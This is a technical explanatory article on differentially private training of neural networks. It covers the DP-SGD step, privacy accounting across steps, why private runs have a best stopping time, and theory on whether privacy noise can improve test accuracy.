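# Early stopping and the effect of privacy noise on generalisation in differentially private training of neural networks

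## Private gradient descent, overfitting and early stopping

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model so that the finished model reveals little about any single training example. The usual algorithm limits how much one example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise to the change. Early stopping, a much older technique, ends training before the model has fitted its training data as closely as it could. It is relevant to private training because each step weakens the privacy guarantee, which is a reason to keep runs short, and because researchers disagree on whether the added noise improves, reduces or barely affects accuracy on new data.

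### What differential privacy guarantees

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy (DP) in 2006, originally for databases that answer statistical queries. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset". The guarantee is a property of a randomised algorithm (here, the whole training run), and it compares what the algorithm does on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

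Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a neural network, the output is the list of trained weights. The number ε limits the factor by which one example can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for outputs where that limit fails. Together they form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee.

When comparing papers, it matters which datasets they treat as neighbours and what value of δ they use. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) lets neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one example. Other papers swap one example for another, which makes the same ε roughly twice as strong a guarantee, according to the survey *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023). The survey also advises keeping δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of examples. An algorithm that revealed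 each person's presence with probability δ could still satisfy the definition, and it would expose δn people on average. The Gaussian noise used in training fails less drastically, because a looser bound still holds where the ε bound fails.

ε limits how much an attacker with the trained model can learn about whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set. Suppose the attacker initially thinks the chances are even. With δ = 0, *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) bounds the attacker's belief after seeing the model by 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. An attacker who started at 1% could reach 2.7% at ε = 1 and about 97% at ε = 8. On this reading, the guarantee protects the patient at ε = 1 but is almost useless at ε = 8.

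That is too pessimistic for the algorithms people run in practice. A single (ε, δ) pair is one point on a curve of guarantees, and Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, computed the full curve for an image classifier trained at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who accepts false alarms on 10% of the people who were not in the data can correctly identify at most 61% of those who were. The (ε, δ) pair alone would allow 99.95%. At ε = 1, their conversion for Gaussian noise gives a ceiling of about 16%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. So ε = 8 gives real but moderate protection. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and above that they would not rely on the formal guarantee alone.

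Stronger privacy usually lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the private classifiers that Gomez and colleagues list reach 81.4% at ε = 8 but 56.8% at the stricter ε = 1.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this on a random batch of examples at each step. DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi and colleagues made standard, changes what happens between computing the gradients and moving the weights:

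new weights = old weights − (η/B) · (sum of clipped gradients + σC·z).

Here η is the step size, B is the batch size, C is the clipping length, σ is the noise multiplier, and z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight. For example, a model might have two weights and be trained with B = 4, C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
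| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |

Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the others unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (1.4, 1.4). Suppose the privacy noise is (−0.6, 0.8). The noisy sum is then (0.8, 2.2). Dividing by four gives (0.2, 0.55), and the weights move by (−0.02, −0.055). Plain SGD on the same batch would have moved them by (−0.095, −0.14), with example 1 contributing most of the change.

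After clipping, adding or removing any one example changes the sum by at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs a change of that size. Without clipping, a gradient's length has no general upper limit, so we couldn't determine how much noise is enough. The noise averages out to zero over many draws, but clipping biases the step in a consistent direction because it reduces the influence of the examples that the model currently gets most wrong.

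Larger batches reduce the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient, which has standard deviation σC/B. This is 0.25 in the toy example. The ε = 8 classifier on CIFAR-10 used a noise multiplier of 9.4 and about 16,384 images per step, so the standard deviation was less than 0.0006C. But noise is added separately for every weight, so in a network with a million weights its total length would be about 0.57C at these settings, while the clipped average can never be longer than C. This is why people often worry that privacy harms large networks most.

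Abadi and colleagues add noise to the gradients during training rather than to the final weights, because there is generally no tight description of how the final weights depend on one example, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. Once a noisy gradient is private, nothing computed from it can reveal more, though the privacy loss adds up over successive steps. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) restates the same step unchanged ten years later.

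DP-GD uses all n examples at every step instead of sampling batches. It loses the privacy benefit of random sampling (an example left out of a batch leaks nothing at that step) but is much easier to analyse, so most of the theory concerns it. *Privacy for free in the overparameterized regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) keeps clipping and scales the noise to 2C/n, since swapping one example for another can change the clipped sum by 2C. It also multiplies the noise by the square root of the step size, which makes it possible to study the limit of ever smaller steps. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) add Gaussian noise to the gradient without clipping, so their theorems don't cover how clipping affects learning.

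### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Theorists often work with the loss instead, a smooth penalty that also depends on the model's confidence. Loss and error usually rise and fall together, but a model can classify nearly everything correctly and still have a poor test loss if its margins are small.

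A model overfits when it does well on the training set by picking up accidents of those particular examples, so that the gap is wide. It underfits when it has not learned enough even to do well on the training set; both errors are then high and the gap is typically small. Ding and colleagues illustrate the accidents with photographs of cars. The wheel tells the network something about the label, and the background is data noise. A large enough network can label every training photograph correctly by memorising backgrounds, and this is no help with the next car. (Data noise sits in the inputs and would be there without any privacy. Privacy noise comes from the training algorithm.)

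Early stopping is one of the oldest defences against overfitting. In a typical run that overfits, training error keeps falling while test error falls for a time and then climbs. The practitioner therefore sets some examples aside, checks the model on them at intervals, and stops training when its performance on them starts to worsen. Neural-network researchers were doing this by 1989, and applied mathematicians had used the same technique on unstable equations since at least 1974.

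### Why stopping early resembles a ridge penalty

Regularisation is anything that steers training towards simpler solutions or ones that generalise better. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. Ridge regression, the textbook case, adds λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Implicit regularisation comes from the training procedure itself. Early stopping is an example, and its effect in linear regression has an exact formula.

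Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, start gradient descent at zero and let the steps become very small. The problem then splits into separate directions in the input data. Along a direction where the data have variance s, the coefficient approaches its least-squares value at a rate proportional to s. After time t, meaning step size times number of steps, it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the way. Ridge regression instead keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares value. With λ = 1/t the two behave alike, as these values for t = 10 show:

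| Variance s of the direction | Kept by stopping at t = 10 | Kept by ridge at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |

Both methods mostly keep what they find along directions where the inputs vary a lot, and mostly discard the rest. That is sensible, because the least-squares estimate is least reliable where the inputs hardly vary. If b is the true coefficient along a direction and v the variance of the random part of the labels, the expected squared error there at time t is

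b² · e^(−2ts) + (v/n) · (1 − e^(−ts))²/s.

The first term is the error from what the model has not yet learned, and the second is the error from fitting random variation in the labels. Training longer reduces the first and increases the second, so a good stopping time balances them.

Early stopping and ridge regression are also similar in accuracy. Ali and colleagues proved that, for any stopping time t and any inputs, the risk of early stopping (the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients) is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. When both methods are optimally tuned and the risk is averaged over possible true coefficients, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) showed that when the true relationship is linear, the risk of suitably stopped gradient descent is at most a constant multiple of ridge's,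 while on some problems even optimally tuned ridge has a higher risk than gradient descent, by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size.

Regularisers can also be redundant. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) combines early stopping with a ridge penalty and finds that stopping early helps only when the penalty is below its best value. The benefit of a regulariser, including privacy noise, thus depends on what else is already restraining the model.

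### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The idea that privacy noise regularises goes back at least to *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (Khatri, 2017), which proposed DP-SGD as a remedy for overfitting. Khatri argued that overfitting can come from learning too much about individual records, and that DP limits this. But the idea can mean three different things.

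**Privacy noise narrows the generalisation gap.** This is the weakest claim and the best supported, since theorems derive a small gap from privacy alone. But a model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. When ε and δ are both zero, the output does not depend on the data, so the gap is zero on average and the model is useless. Suppose instead that a non-private model has 0% training error and 20% test error, and a private one has 23% and 25%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, but the private model is worse because its test error is 5 points higher.

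In linear regression without clipping, adding privacy noise does not lower test error on average if the model, data, step size and number of steps stay the same. The gradient is a linear function of the weights, so the noisy run ends at the noiseless run's final weights plus a weighted sum of independent random draws with mean zero. Averaged over the draws, the squared error on new inputs equals that of the noiseless run plus the variance this sum adds to the predictions, which is never negative. If noise helps a neural network in the same comparison, the benefit must come from something linear regression lacks, such as nonlinear activation functions.

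Large benchmarks suggest that private training has higher test error than the best non-private training, which can use a ridge-type penalty, a different step size, its own best stopping time, or anything else that works. If private training had lower error, it would be attractive even to people with no interest in privacy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Ponomareva and colleagues report 32.4% accuracy for the best private model trained without extra data at ε = 8, against 76.8% for the same network trained without privacy.

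Papers often infer the third claim from the second. *LLM-CEG* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 300 short sentences from patient records and reports "DP as implicit regularization" as a novel finding. On general text, the private versions had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) of 119 to 122, compared with 180 for the non-private version. But by the paper's own account, the non-private version had rapidly overfitted the 300 sentences, so the comparison does not show whether noise works better than a shorter run or a little weight decay. General text also has a different distribution from the patient records used for fine-tuning.

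*Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) has a similar problem. Some of its private classifiers outperform non-private ones on datasets with about as many features as examples, and the paper credits the noise with suppressing overfitting. This is the setting where a well-chosen ridge penalty should help most, so that is the comparison one would want to see. (The noise there also enters through the loss or the finished weights, not through gradient steps.)

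A private model may also outperform a non-private one only because it stopped training earlier. This can happen when the private run ends because its privacy budget has run out, while the non-private run continues until it overfits. Attributing the difference to the noise requires comparing the two models at the same step, or each at its own best step.

Recent theory has produced three main views:

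- Shi and colleagues hold that privacy noise can raise test accuracy, and they construct a classification task with a fairly weak signal on which a small network trained by DP-GD, stopped in time, beats the same network trained without noise.
- Ding and colleagues hold that privacy noise harms learning, since on a very similar task private training needs a stronger signal relative to the data noise and, unless the budget is extremely small, still memorises data noise wherever non-private training does.
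- Bombari and Mondelli hold that privacy can be almost free, because in a wide network that trains only its last layer, DP-GD with enough examples and the right stopping time ends up with nearly the same test loss as ordinary gradient descent.

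## Why the number of steps matters for both privacy and accuracy

Every step of DP-GD uses the private data again, so a longer run must either weaken the privacy guarantee or add more noise at each step. The extra noise limits how close the final weights can get to the solution that training is converging towards. A private run therefore usually has a best number of steps, even on problems where a non-private run could continue indefinitely without harm.

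### How the privacy cost adds up

Suppose an attacker sees the noisy gradient from one full-batch step and wants to know whether a particular patient's scan was in the data. The privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times more likely this noisy gradient is with the scan in the data than without it. If the loss is zero, the attacker learns nothing, while a large positive loss is strong evidence that the scan was there. The loss is random because it depends on the noise.

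Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that with Gaussian noise the privacy loss is also Gaussian. For a noise multiplier σ, its mean is at most 1/(2σ²) and its standard deviation at most 1/σ. With σ = 20 these bounds are 0.00125 and 0.05, so one step reveals very little. Over many steps the losses add up, and so do their means and variances. The bounds on the total's mean and standard deviation are 0.125 and 0.5 after 100 steps, and 0.5 and 1 after 400 steps.

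The usual accounting rule comes from Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Their measure of privacy cost, ρ, equals this mean when the noise is Gaussian. They proved that ρ adds up over steps even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in gradient descent, where earlier noise has already moved the weights. For T full-batch steps,

ρ = T/(2σ²) and ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

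The second formula is a bound on the tail of the distribution: the total privacy loss exceeds this ε with probability at most δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives:

| Steps T | Noise multiplier σ | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.125 | 2.5 |

Taking four times as many steps roughly doubles ε, and doubling the noise multiplier brings it back down. The formula slightly overestimates ε. Steinke also gives the exact relation between ε and δ for Gaussian noise, and solving it for these cases shows the same pattern, with values of about 2.0 and 4.4 instead of 2.5 and 5.3.

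An older rule, basic composition, adds up the ε of each step. Under that rule, keeping the same budget over 400 steps instead of 100 would take four times the noise, not twice. It allows for the worst case, in which the noise happens to help the attacker at every step. In Steinke's example of k answers with Laplace noise, the worst case requires all k random draws to be positive, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. The small allowance δ lets the analyst ignore outcomes this rare.

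Training on random batches reduces the privacy loss, but Abadi and colleagues showed that the noise multiplier σ must still grow as q√T, where q is the fraction of the data in each batch and T is the number of steps. With 1% batches, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they calculated a privacy loss of ε ≈ 1.26 after 10,000 steps and ε ≈ 2.55 after 40,000.

All of these sums assume that the attacker may see every intermediate step. For some loss functions, researchers have proved that the privacy loss stops growing with more steps if the trainer releases only the final weights.

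### More steps mean more noise in each one

People usually fix the privacy budget first and then look for the best run within it. Solving the formula for the noise gives σ² = T/(2ρ), so at a fixed budget the variance of the noise in each step must grow in proportion to the number of steps.

This rule appears throughout the literature in different notation. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) uses a noise variance proportional to T. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (Avella-Medina, Bradshaw and Loh, 2021) measures privacy on another scale, on which each of T steps may use 1/√T of the total, so the standard deviation of the noise again grows as √T.

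The trainer has to choose the length of the run in advance, because it determines how much noise is added in the first step. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, make this point about systems in which phones or hospitals keep their own data and send only noisy gradients to a server.

Planning a shorter run lets the trainer use less noise per step for the same privacy budget. Halting a longer run early uses less of the budget instead. Suppose someone plans 400 steps with σ = 40, for a budget of ε = 2.5, and halts after 100 without using the private data to decide when to stop. The run has used ε ≈ 1.2, but each step had twice the noise of a run planned for 100 steps at ε = 2.5.

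### A U-shaped error curve

The effect on accuracy is easiest to see with a single weight w and the loss w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. Training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.05. The gradient is w itself, so each step multiplies w by 0.95 and then adds privacy noise. Suppose that, to stay within the budget, the noise must add a variance of 10⁻⁵·T to w at every step of a run of length T. The expected squared distance from the minimum at the end is then

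0.95^(2T) + 10⁻⁵ · T · (1 − 0.95^(2T))/0.0975.

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second is the error from the noise. Each step shrinks the noise from earlier steps by the same factor as the initial error, which multiplies the variance of that noise by 0.95² = 0.9025. Summing the remaining variance from all the steps gives the fraction in the formula, where 0.0975 is 1 − 0.9025.

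| Planned steps T | Remaining initial error | Error from privacy noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12851 | 0.00179 | 0.13030 |
| 40 | 0.01652 | 0.00403 | 0.02055 |
| 50 | 0.00592 | 0.00510 | 0.01102 |
| 70 | 0.00076 | 0.00717 | 0.00793 |
| 200 | 0.00000 | 0.02051 | 0.02051 |

The total is lowest, at about 0.0079, after 67 steps. Stopping at 40 steps is about as bad as continuing to 200, so the total rises faster below 67 steps than above it. When the best number of steps for this problem is uncertain, a slightly long run is therefore safer than a slightly short one.

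In this example, the noise error rises mainly because every step of a longer run has more noise. Noise from much earlier steps shrinks to almost nothing, so the error would level off if the noise per step were fixed. Noise does accumulate in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because little pulls the weight back. With no pull at all, T steps that each add a variance of 10⁻⁵·T leave a total variance of 10⁻⁵·T².

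The training curve of a single run doesn't show whether a shorter planned run would have been more accurate. In the run planned for 200 steps, the expected error falls throughout and settles near 0.0205, but a run planned for 70 steps would have ended at 0.0079. Stopping the 200-step run at step 70 doesn't match that result, because its noise is too large and the error at that point is 0.0213. The U-shape appears only in a comparison of separate runs with different planned lengths.

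A smaller step size increases the best number of steps, because each step moves the weight less. Each step also adds less of the gradient's noise to the weight. With a step size of 0.025, the lowest error is still about 0.0079, but it takes 136 steps to reach. In both cases the step size times the number of steps is about 3.4, and for small steps the whole error curve depends almost entirely on this product. A rule like "stop after 70 steps" is therefore of little use without the step size. Bombari and Mondelli also derive the stopping time for their wide network as a value of this product.

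The best number of steps also increases with the amount of data, but only logarithmically. Ten times as many examples make the noise in the averaged gradient ten times smaller, so its variance falls by a factor of 100. The best number of steps then rises from 67 to 112, while the lowest error falls from 0.0079 to about 0.00013. Theorems about more realistic problems show the same pattern. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a privacy error of order √T/n for DP-GD, with T of order log n.

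### How far the example generalises

Brown and colleagues showed that in linear regression, if no gradient is long enough to be clipped, the weights after t steps are the sum of the least-squares solution, a remainder of the starting error that shrinks geometrically, and Gaussian noise. Each direction in the data therefore behaves like w above, at a rate that depends on how much the inputs vary along it. Clipping would break this formula, but they also proved that with Gaussian data, a suitable clipping length and enough examples, clipping very rarely occurs.

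Auddy and colleagues proved a similar result for a broader class of models, including logistic regression under suitable conditions. Their upper bound on the squared error of the estimated coefficients has one term that shrinks geometrically with the number of steps, another that grows in proportion to it, and a third, from having a finite sample, that doesn't depend on it. The bound can rise even if the error doesn't, so their simulations are useful evidence. They generated data from a known logistic regression and averaged the error over 100 repetitions. The error fell at first as they added steps. At the stronger of their two privacy settings, it then climbed sharply above the non-private curve, especially beyond 100 steps. Even this setting gave weak privacy, with ε at about 12 by the formula above for δ = 10⁻⁵. At the weaker setting, which added less noise, the error stayed much closer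 to the non-private curve.

But the upturn isn't inevitable. The 2025 paper on statistical inference also analyses a form of DP-SGD, and finds a privacy error of order 1/n whatever the number of steps. Its formulas divide the effect of the noise by √T over the run, which would offset the growth in the noise itself. So the way a method combines its steps can matter as much as the number of steps. The simple U-shape applies to methods like DP-GD that use a constant step size and return the last set of weights.

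### The same curve in an attention model

In *How Private is Your Attention?*, Bonnerjee, Yeon and colleagues (2025) found the curve in a simplified language model. They studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each prompt contains L inputs with their answers, followed by one input without an answer. The answers are a linear function of the inputs, but the coefficients differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to learn a general way of inferring them.

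The model is a single linear attention head. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates the items in a prompt to one another, and the linear version leaves out the usual nonlinear function. After some simplifications, the prediction depends linearly on a D × D weight matrix, where D is the number of features in each input. Training the head is then a ridge regression, which Bonnerjee and colleagues solve by full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The privacy guarantee protects a whole training prompt, not a single input within it.

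The experiment on stopping used N = 1,000 training prompts and set both L and D to about √N, or roughly 31, which gives the model about as many weights as there are prompts. The privacy budget was ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The number of steps ranged from 1 to 480, and for each value the error on 500 held-out prompts was averaged over 500 trials. The error fell until about 140 steps and then rose. Without privacy noise, it fell over the whole range.

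This is good evidence for the U-shape, since the two curves differ only in their noise. But the optimum of 140 steps is a poor guide to where to stop a well-tuned run, because it depends on an inefficient way of accounting for privacy. Bonnerjee and colleagues divide ε and δ equally among the steps and use basic composition, so the variance of their noise grows at least as fast as T², rather than T. At 140 steps, their rule gives a noise multiplier of about 1,000, while the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) requires only about 72 for the same budget. With 14 times less noise, the error would be lower and the best stopping point would very likely come later.

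### Two separate reasons to stop early

Training is usually stopped early to prevent overfitting, but privacy noise is a separate reason to stop early, even when a model does not overfit. The example with a single weight w contains no data, so w cannot overfit, but it still has a best number of steps. The attention head had a ridge penalty to limit overfitting, and its error never rose in non-private training but did rise in private training.

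Overfitting widens the gap between training and test error, but running private training for too many steps for its privacy budget may not. The noise keeps the weights away from the solution that fits the training data, so training error and test error can rise together, and someone who monitored only the gap could miss the problem.

A well-chosen ridge penalty can replace early stopping as a defence against overfitting, but privacy is still a reason to stop early, because the number of steps determines how much noise each step needs. The penalty can help somewhat with this noise, since it pulls the weights back in directions where the loss would otherwise be flat and noise would accumulate.

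More data reduces both problems, but it reduces the privacy problem faster. In the linear regression that Brown and colleagues analyse, the squared error from random variation in the labels falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and the squared error from privacy noise falls as 1/n². If we ignore constants and logarithms in their bound, the two errors are equal when n is the number of weights divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.125, the value for ε = 2.5 in the table above, they are equal at eight examples per weight. Privacy noise is the larger source of error when there are far fewer examples than this, and it adds little to the error of an ordinary least-squares fit when there are far more.

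When overfitting and privacy are both reasons to stop early, privacy can only make the best stopping point earlier, because it adds an error that grows with the length of the run. A well-planned private run may therefore end before overfitting begins.

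## The view that privacy noise can improve test accuracy

In the examples so far, privacy noise only added error, and stopping early limited that error. Shi and colleagues constructed a classification task on which the noise also helps. They proved that ordinary gradient descent memorises the training examples of this task and predicts poorly on new ones, whereas DP-GD, stopped at the right time, classifies at least 99% of new examples correctly. This is the strongest argument that privacy noise can help, because it includes a mechanism and not just a higher score for a noisy model.

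### The data

Each input consists of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch contains the signal, which is a fixed vector μ if the label is +1 and −μ if the label is −1. The other contains data noise, a new random vector ξ for each example, with a standard deviation of σ_p in each coordinate. One coin flip determines the label, and another determines which patch holds the signal. The data noise is perpendicular to μ and independent of the label. In the earlier example of car photographs, the wheel would be the signal and the background the data noise.

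The task would be trivial if μ were known, but learning μ is hard because the data noise can be much longer than the signal. The noise has a typical length of σ_p√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), and at an SNR of 1/15 the data noise is 15 times as long as the signal. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data model and points out that when d is far larger than the number of examples, a network can reach a small training loss from the data noise alone. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the network can learn the label for each ξ separately. This doesn't help it classify a new example, which has a new ξ.

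### The network and its slow region

The network has two groups of m filters, one for each label. A filter is a vector w of d weights, and its response to a patch is its inner product with that patch. The network passes every response through an activation function φ, averages the results within each group, and subtracts the −1 group's average from the +1 group's. The sign of this output f is the predicted label. Training changes only the filters, by gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), where y is the true label.

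Shi and colleagues use an activation function called the Huberized ReLU. It is zero for negative z, and otherwise

φ(z) = z^q / (q·κ^(q−1)) for z up to κ, and φ(z) = z − κ + κ/q beyond it,

where q is at least 3. The slope of this function matters more than its value, because training multiplies each filter's gradient by it. The slope is (z/κ)^(q−1) below the threshold κ and exactly 1 above it. With q = 3, a filter whose response is a hundredth of κ has a slope of 0.0001, so it hardly moves. An ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive response and therefore has no slow region.

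All the filters start inside this slow region because the starting weights are very small. The region is also narrow, since the theorems for DP-GD require κ to be smaller than roughly SNR/m, which is 1/1,500 for 100 filters per group and an SNR of 1/15. An earlier study of networks with this activation, *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data in Training Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), treated κ and q as constants that don't depend on the size of the network. To meet the DP-GD condition, someone would have to match the activation function to both the network and the data.

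### Why ordinary gradient descent memorises

To follow what a filter learns, Shi and colleagues split its weights into parts. They took this technique from *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), which used it to find the conditions under which such a network mainly learns signal or mainly memorises data noise. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) later extended it to the ordinary ReLU. The gradient is always a combination of the vectors in the training data, so after any number of steps

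w = starting weights + jγ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where j is the filter's group, +1 or −1. The coefficient γ measures signal learning, and ρᵢ measures how far the filter has memorised the data noise of training example i.

At each step, γ grows by

(η/m) · ‖μ‖² · (the average over all examples of sᵢ · φ′(response to example i's signal)),

and, for an example with the filter's own label, ρᵢ grows by

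(η/nm) · ‖ξᵢ‖² · sᵢ · φ′(response to ξᵢ).

The factor sᵢ is the slope of the loss. It is about 1/2 at the start of training and approaches zero once the network fits example i confidently.

Every example contains the signal, so all of them contribute to its growth. Each data-noise vector occurs in only one example, but it is longer than the signal. If the slope φ′ is 1 for both, the signal grows faster as long as 1/SNR is below about √n. In the slow region, the slope increases with the filters' response, and the filters start with a larger response to the data noise because it is longer. The data noise therefore reaches κ first in this region whenever 1/SNR is above about n^(1/q), a lower threshold than √n.

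Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, q = 3 and 1/SNR = 15. The growth rates below omit the factors shared by the signal and the data noise.

| | Signal | Data noise of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting response, as a share of κ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Slope at that response | 0.000001 | 0.000225 |
| Growth per step at that slope | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |
| Growth per step once the slope is 1 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

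At the start, the data noise grows 100 times as fast as the signal and reaches κ about seven times sooner. Above κ the signal would grow more than twice as fast, but it never reaches κ under ordinary gradient descent. Once the responses to the data noise pass κ, the network quickly fits its training examples. The factors sᵢ then shrink towards zero, so the signal's growth slows while it is still below κ.

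Theorem 1 makes this precise. It assumes that 1/SNR is above about n^(1/q), that the dimension is very high, and that the starting weights and the step size are small. With high probability:

- the training loss falls below any chosen target;
- the test loss is at least 0.1 at every step up to that point;
- the test error is at least 0.11 from a certain step onwards.

The result on test error also requires an upper limit on the starting weights. Shi and colleagues attribute this requirement to technical difficulties and expect that it could be relaxed.

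These lower bounds probably understate how badly the network does. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.69 and a test error of 0.5, and a network that has learned almost no signal should do little better. The figure of 0.11 comes from a cautious argument about new examples. Shifting a new data-noise vector slightly towards one that the network has memorised changes the output by more than the tiny learned signal could offset, so the data noise must outweigh the signal for at least one of the two vectors. The shift changes how likely such vectors are by at most about 1%. Data noise therefore decides the output for at least 23% of new examples. The labels are assigned at random with equal probability, so about half of those predictions are wrong.

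### How privacy noise gets the signal started

Privacy noise of standard deviation σ_b adds −η times the sum of all the noise draws so far to the filter's weights. Along μ, this sum is a random walk. After t steps, it has typically changed the filter's response to the signal by ησ_b‖μ‖√t, so a change of κ takes about κ²/(ησ_b‖μ‖)² steps. If ησ_b‖μ‖ is 0.001 and κ is 0.01, that is 100 steps. Some of the m filters in a group cross sooner than others, and the proof needs only one in each group to have crossed.

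The noise is as likely to push a filter the wrong way as the right way. About half of the +1 filters drift towards −μ and start responding to examples with the label −1. The gradient corrects this, because an example that activates a filter in the wrong group pushes that filter back towards its own group's signal. The formula for γ reflects this correction, since every term in it is positive or zero. A large enough displacement in either direction takes the filter out of the slow region, and the gradient then moves it in the right direction. Noise with a mean of zero can therefore produce a consistent benefit here, but not in linear regression without clipping, where the model has no slow region to escape from.

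The random walk also moves the responses to data noise past κ, typically sooner because those vectors are longer, so DP-GD still memorises the data noise. By Theorem 2, it can also bring the training loss below any target if it runs for long enough with little enough privacy noise. But the signal now grows at a slope of 1, where it has the advantage over data noise. Once the network has learned enough signal, the memorised data noise does little harm, because the ξ of a new example is nearly perpendicular to all the memorised ones.

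Shi and colleagues suggest that the noise may act as regularisation. If so, it is unusual, because it pushes the weights out of a flat region where they would otherwise stay, whereas a ridge penalty and early stopping restrain them. The proof depends on the filters getting past κ, so it leaves open whether something other than privacy noise could have the same effect.

### The range of signal strengths where this works

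The two growth comparisons give the range in which DP-GD provably does better. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

n^(1/q) ≤ 1/SNR ≤ √n.

When 1/SNR is below this range, the signal is strong enough for ordinary gradient descent to learn. Above it, the data noise grows faster than the signal even at a slope of 1, so leaving the slow region no longer favours the signal. The paper also gives an upper limit of √d/m², but its requirement on d makes that limit looser than √n. With q = 3, the range for 1/SNR is about 10 to 32 for 1,000 examples and 100 to 1,000 for a million. The range is wider for larger q and would vanish at q = 2, where n^(1/q) equals √n.

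Huang and colleagues studied a network with q = 2 on the same kind of data, with 1/SNR above √n, and found that a different kind of noise helps: flipping a small random share of the training labels at each step. They proved that ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 0.24 in this setting, while gradient descent with label flipping has a test error close to zero when d is much larger than n². The flips limit how much the network memorises any one example's data noise. They also keep the training loss from vanishing, so the network goes on learning the signal. Flipping labels also helped when Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, and it helped more as the pictures got noisier.

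This makes it more plausible that randomness in training can help a network find a weak signal. It supports the claim about privacy noise only indirectly, because label flipping suppresses memorisation, whereas in the argument for DP-GD the network keeps memorising and the noise helps it start learning the signal.

### What early stopping does in the proof

The main result, Theorem 3, is that DP-GD has a test error of at most 0.01 when it stops after about m/(η‖μ‖²) steps and the variance of the privacy noise is set to about SNR²/(ηm³).

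The stopping time follows from the growth rates. The conditions make the step size large enough for the random walk to cross κ within a fixed number of steps. After that, each step adds about η‖μ‖²/m to a filter's response to the signal, up to constants, so the response is of order 1 after m/(η‖μ‖²) steps. Since the proof relies on only one filter per group having crossed, the signal in the averaged output is at least of order 1/m.

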